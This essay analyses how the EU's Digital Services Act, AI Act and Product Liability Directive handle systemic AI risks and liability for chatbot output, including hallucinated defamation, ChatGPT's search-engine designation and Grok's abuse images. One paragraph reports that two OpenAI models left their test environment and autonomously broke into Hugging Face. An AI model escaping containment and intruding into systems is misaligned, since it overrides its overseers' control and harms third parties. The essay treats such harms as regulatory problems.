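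They apply the two laws to discrimination, environmental damage and hallucinations, meaning false or misleading statements that a model generates. The laws differ most clearly on hallucinations. A very large search engine might add an AI feature that invents voting procedures, or makes up crimes and attributes them to real people. Invented voting procedures are a risk to elections, and invented crimes are a risk to fundamental rights. Article 34 of the DSA lists both risks, so the company has to assess them.

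Under the AI Act, the company could reply that hallucination is not specific to the most advanced models. The research that Hacker and colleagues cite generally found that it becomes less common as models improve. In one 2024 study the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but the trend means that, oddly, the Act's definition fits hallucination less well as models get better, even if the remaining errors still do a great deal of harm.

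However, a more advanced model may present a false statement more convincingly, with what look like proper sources, so people are more likely to act on it. Hacker and colleagues think this leaves, at best, "a narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk. Under the Code, companies are to consider a model's tendency to hallucinate, but hallucination is not one of the four specified risks.

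Under their own criteria, hallucination becomes systemic when false statements reach people across the EU, spread through products built on the model, and erode trust in shared sources of information, including evidence in court. Correcting individual errors would not easily restore that trust. An isolated falsehood does not meet these criteria, even one as serious as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder.

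The example is a convincing criticism of the AI Act's definition but a weaker argument for the DSA, which covers a model only when a very large service uses it. A chatbot outside such a service could hallucinate just as often without triggering Article 34. The DSA also does not define systemic risk, so it avoids the difficulty of doing so.

Palumbo thinks the two definitions may differ little in practice. Harm to "society as a whole" can cover almost anything. Both laws also rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so the AI Act's explicit market condition may change little.

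### Dangers that come before users

Hacker and colleagues accept that a law may limit its duties to certain models for practical reasons, as long as it states that limit separately from the definition of risk. There is a good case for basing the limit on capability. *AI Act and DSA*, a summary of a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, points out that the risks in the AI Act begin with the model, before anyone has built an application, while the DSA's arise from a service in use. A model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous even with one malicious user, and once people have downloaded it, nobody can reliably withdraw it. A user threshold like the DSA's 45 million would therefore impose duties on such a model too late.

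An incident in the summer of 2026 also involved a danger that did not depend on how many customers the AI models had. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

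However, training compute is only a rough guide to capability. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but smaller models trained on better data can outperform larger ones. Kutterer expected the threshold to become less useful over time for this reason. The European AI Forum went too far when it objected in 2023 that the number of operations gives no indication of how risky a model is.

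The criteria also miss specialised models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, a protein-design model, could make it easier to carry out four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. ESM3 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and it probably doesn't count as general-purpose because the Commission's guidelines use language generation as a criterion.

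### Lawful speech and dangerous capabilities

Husovec argued for limited risk management with social networks in mind. His limit keeps regulators from deciding which lawful speech companies should suppress. A model that can break into computers is dangerous because of its capabilities rather than anyone's speech, so the limit barely applies if the AI Office tells its developer to restrict access or improve security. The same is true of most measures against loss of control.

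Weapons are a harder case because much of the relevant science is lawful to publish, and a model that refuses to discuss anything near it will also turn away students and vaccine researchers. The limit helps somewhat here, because a regulator does not have to list forbidden topics in biology to require that a model not give substantial assistance to someone building a weapon.

Husovec thinks Article 34 of the DSA is too general to provide a legal basis for restricting speech. Article 55 of the AI Act is at least as general, so by his reasoning it can't provide one either. This limit matters as much for harmful manipulation under the AI Act as it does under the DSA. A regulator who told a company to make its model less persuasive about immigration, for example, would be shaping what millions of people read about a subject on which they may lawfully disagree.

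Husovec's principle of shared burden fits dangerous capabilities less well. People can learn to be warier of scams, but they can do little to protect themselves from a pathogen that a stranger has designed. Letting a company leave part of the risk in place is also harder to accept. Under the Code, companies therefore commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

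If a company judges badly, Article 93 allows the Commission to have the model withdrawn from the market. Withdrawal would end all of the model's lawful uses, which is a much bigger step than removing a post. Chander's concern about what a partisan regulator could do with the DSA applies here too, even when the danger has nothing to do with speech.

### California's version

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also starts from capability. As enacted, it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million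 per violation, far less than a fine based on a percentage of worldwide turnover.

The law resembles the DSA in putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies and having them propose their own safeguards. This resemblance is not evidence of borrowing, and the law's legislative findings refer to the recommendations of a California working group on frontier models. Large developers have to publish their frameworks, which gives the public more to read than Article 55 of the AI Act does, but the law doesn't require outside audits of those frameworks.

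## Who answers for what an AI system says

Husovec's case for limited liability assumes that somebody else wrote the material. A printer can't vet every job, but the customer who wrote a libel still has to answer for it. When a chatbot makes a false claim, there may be no such author to hold responsible, because the user typed a question and the company's model composed the reply.

In an October 2024 interview with Hendrix, Husovec said that the DSA does not "necessarily cover" standalone generative AI, which he called "a very different service". The DSA deals with services that distribute people's expression to the public. A chatbot can help people create things, but its basic purpose is not to distribute their work. He thought that generative AI built into a service the DSA already regulates would probably be covered, and gave Snapchat as an example. The gap didn't worry him much, because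 he expected people to keep caring about what others post.

Husovec published his book *Principles of the Digital Services Act* that August. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, quotes it to support the point that the DSA does not exhaustively list the parts of a service that can create risk. Yaşar infers that an AI model built into a platform is one of those parts. This fits what Husovec told Hendrix, but it is Yaşar who applies the point to AI models.

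### The same false claim, posted and generated

Suppose a user of a social network falsely posts that a named accountant stole from her clients. The user wrote the claim, so the accountant can sue the user under national defamation law. The platform only stores the post, and Article 6 of the DSA protects the platform from liability until it knows the post is illegal.

The accountant can create that knowledge by sending a notice. If the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the platform must remove the post promptly or lose its immunity. This test is hard to apply to defamation, because a moderator usually can't tell whether the accountant stole. A platform that loses its immunity is liable only if the accountant also wins under national law. In either case, its diligence duties require it to handle the notice carefully and, if it removes the post, to give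 the user reasons.

Suppose a prospective client asks a chatbot whether the accountant is trustworthy, and it answers that she stole from her clients, though no website says so. Because the client only asked a question, the company behind the chatbot is the obvious candidate for author or publisher of the claim, but national courts have to decide whether it is either. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over its chatbot Grok's false claim that a campaign group received taxpayers' money.

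Immunity is hard to justify here because Article 6 protects a host only for information that a user provided. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo point out that a chatbot's user provides only the prompt. The company may therefore be liable from the first false answer, before anyone has complained. But the accountant still has to prove her case. Where national law requires fault, she has to show that the company was careless, even though no employee saw the sentence.

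She may also have fewer procedural rights than before. The DSA's rules on notices apply to hosts, so if the chatbot's maker does not host the answer, the DSA doesn't entitle her to a reporting tool for it. There is also no single post to take down, because deleting one conversation won't stop the model from generating the same answer for the next client. EU data protection law gives her another ground for complaint, since it requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

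Many real cases fall between these two. If the user tells the chatbot to write the accusation, the user has supplied its substance and the company looks more like a printer. If the chatbot finds the accusation on a website and summarises it, the company looks more like a search engine, unless the summary turns an allegation into a fact. If the client copies the chatbot's answer onto a social network, the network gets its usual immunity because a user supplied the words, even though no human composed them.

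### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties this brings, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts Bing at 119 million and Google Search at 364 million.

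The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reasons that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest this, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

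The AI Act supports the Commission's reading. Recital 119 says that AI systems may be used to provide search engines, and gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer. Lawmakers therefore foresaw this use of the DSA two years before the Commission designated ChatGPT.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159.1 million are users of its search function, and many conversations never involve the web. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) suggests that a request for a list of candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Bassini notes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the search function crossed the threshold, but the designation simply names "ChatGPT".

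Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest two ways the DSA's duties could extend to ordinary chat. Article 34 requires a company to assess its service's "related systems" too, and the chat function may be one. Even if it isn't, the company would have to examine the model's training and design, because they affect which sources the search function selects and cites. Snapchat is a precedent against including chat, because the Commission designated it for its social networking and not for its messaging.

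The broad reading seems to me to fit how the product works better, since ChatGPT itself decides when to search during a conversation.

A company can hardly assess the searches while ignoring the conversation around them. The harms that worry Christel Schaldemose, one of the European Parliament's main negotiators on the DSA, arise mostly in conversation. She told Politico that emotional dependency and manipulative design fall outside the DSA's strongest duties if ChatGPT counts only as a search engine. Bassini is more hopeful and thinks the Commission could now require emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk.

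Some of the duties fit chatbots badly even where they clearly apply. One is the duty to offer a recommender option that doesn't use profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory of past sessions might be enough to meet it. But a user can reveal an illness, a job and a political opinion within one session, and the chatbot will use all of it.

Advertising raises a similar problem. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation, and advertisers supply "context hints" about the conversations in which they want to appear. The DSA requires a public ad archive that discloses how advertisers target groups of users. OpenAI could argue that the hints describe conversations, not people, so Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to state that they count as targeting.

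### Search engine, platform, hybrid or neither

The choice of label also affects liability. The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are third-party material, and so would have offered OpenAI a safe harbour. The search engine label largely avoids that implication, but a search engine is also an intermediary service by definition, and the DSA does not specify which of its liability exemptions, if any, a search engine can use.

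In *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi defended the search engine label for ChatGPT before the designation. They argue that people use chatbots in place of traditional search, and that the words "in any format" allow for written answers. They also class ChatGPT's search function as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. Hosting status would add little to OpenAI's immunity, since a company that stores what a user typed hosts that text and not its own reply.

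A more basic obstacle to classing a chatbot as an online platform is that a private chat normally reaches one person. To count as an online platform, a service has to disseminate information to the public, which the DSA defines as making it available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties" at the request of the user who provided it (EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*).

João Pedro Quintais, the editor of the collection on the DMCA and the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is a hybrid that works partly as a search engine, partly as a platform and partly as something closer to a publisher of its own content. This description fits the product best, and it suggests immunity for some functions but not for others. A court would then have to separate retrieved material from generated material, sometimes within one sentence. Ershad Tavanadoost (2026), in *Reconceptualizing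 Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*, proposes a new legal category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries". Legislators would still have to decide how much immunity services in that category deserve.

A standalone chatbot may also fit none of the DSA's categories, which is close to Husovec's view in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* compares one-to-one chatbots with private messaging, which the DSA's hosting rules generally don't cover. On this view, the company has neither immunity nor duties under the DSA.

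Bassini and Palumbo accept that generative AI fits the categories poorly, but they would still treat its providers much like hosts. They propose risk duties and notice procedures (the "stick") together with limited liability (the "carrot"). They argue that companies can't fully predict what their models will produce, and that strict liability would hurt European competitiveness, particularly for smaller firms.

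Part of Husovec's reasoning for protecting platforms from liability also applies to AI companies. OpenAI can't read every answer its chatbot gives, just as a printer can't read every page. If it feared a lawsuit over each answer, it might stop the chatbot from discussing real people at all, including politicians who have been convicted of crimes. The other part of his reasoning fails because there is often no separate author for the victim to sue. An AI company can also retrain its model to change what it says, while a platform has no similar control over its users.

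The bargain is also unnecessary, because diligence duties under the DSA don't depend on immunity. Legislators could impose the duties without granting the immunity. If strict liability for every false sentence is too harsh, they could make companies liable only for carelessness, such as ignoring the accountant's complaint.

### Grok and the platform around it

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That treats the user as responsible for the content, like a printer's customer. But Grok had produced the images, and its account on X had posted many of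 them. X later admitted lapses in xAI's safeguards.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, which was still pending in early December. The Commission clearly has power over X, a designated platform. Its power over Grok is less certain, because Grok also runs on its own website and app, which the Commission has not designated. An order that covered only X could stop Grok's account from posting such images while the Grok app kept making them.

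Yaşar argues that Grok is a "related system" of X under Article 34. Users can open it in a tab on X and post its images directly, and xAI bought X in March 2025. If Yaşar is right, X has to reduce the risks with safeguards in the chatbot and the model as well as on the platform. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system. Yet X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

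If xAI's model poses systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, xAI has duties for the model and X has duties for the platform. Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses this overlap with a presumption that complying with the DSA's risk rules is enough to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties. The presumption has an exception for risks the DSA doesn't cover, which could apply if the model helps someone build a weapon.

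The presumption works only if the platform has examined the model. X's reports did not assess Grok, so they give xAI little basis for relying on the presumption. The recital also doesn't cover Grok's separate app, since it concerns models embedded in designated services.

Rules for the model cannot replace rules for the product either. Bassini and Palumbo use the example of a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The developer can test how the model responds to prompts about suicide, but someone also has to design an interface that warns the user, ends the conversation or contacts emergency services. The AI Act's systemic risk duties concern the model, so if the DSA does not cover the chatbot, its interface may go unexamined.

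Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed its new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in December 2026, or should have enforced its existing rules. Enforcing them would have been enough for Grok on X. The ban is more useful for Grok's standalone app, because it applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a very large platform.

### Suing over an AI system

Neither the DSA nor the AI Act gives people a general right to damages for an AI system's false answer. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would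 withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

The withdrawn proposal would have linked accountability to liability, because a breach of certain AI Act duties could have helped a victim win damages. Without it, victims depend on national rules about fault and proof, which differ across the EU's 27 countries.

The new Product Liability Directive goes further than the abandoned proposal but covers a narrower set of harms. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. A manufacturer that still controls the software can also be liable for defects that an update introduces. Free and open-source software is exempt when developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

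The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose what it knows. They can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and they must presume one if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Some breaches of the AI Act may therefore lead to damages.

Compensation under the directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover reputation, so the accountant can't use it to recover the income she lost when clients left. A family whose child died after conversations with a chatbot could at least bring a claim. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine have sued OpenAI in California over such a death.

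Even for physical injury, a company may argue that the fault lay in information, not in a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after following advice in an Austrian newspaper column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper. The new directive's recitals likewise exclude information from the definition of a product.

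If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker could cite that judgment. The injured user could reasonably reply that the software is meant to compose answers, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink work equally well whatever the column says. The Court has not yet decided this question under the new directive.

The EU therefore uses both accountability and liability for AI, but for different harms. Regulators can fine companies for managing risks badly, and people with physical injuries can sue without proving fault. Husovec's phrase "accountability, not liability" does not describe AI companies' legal position, because no EU law gives them general immunity for what their models generate. In practice, the phrase comes closest to being accurate in cases like the accountant's, where a regulator might fine the company for handling false statements poorly while she struggles to prove fault in a national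 court.
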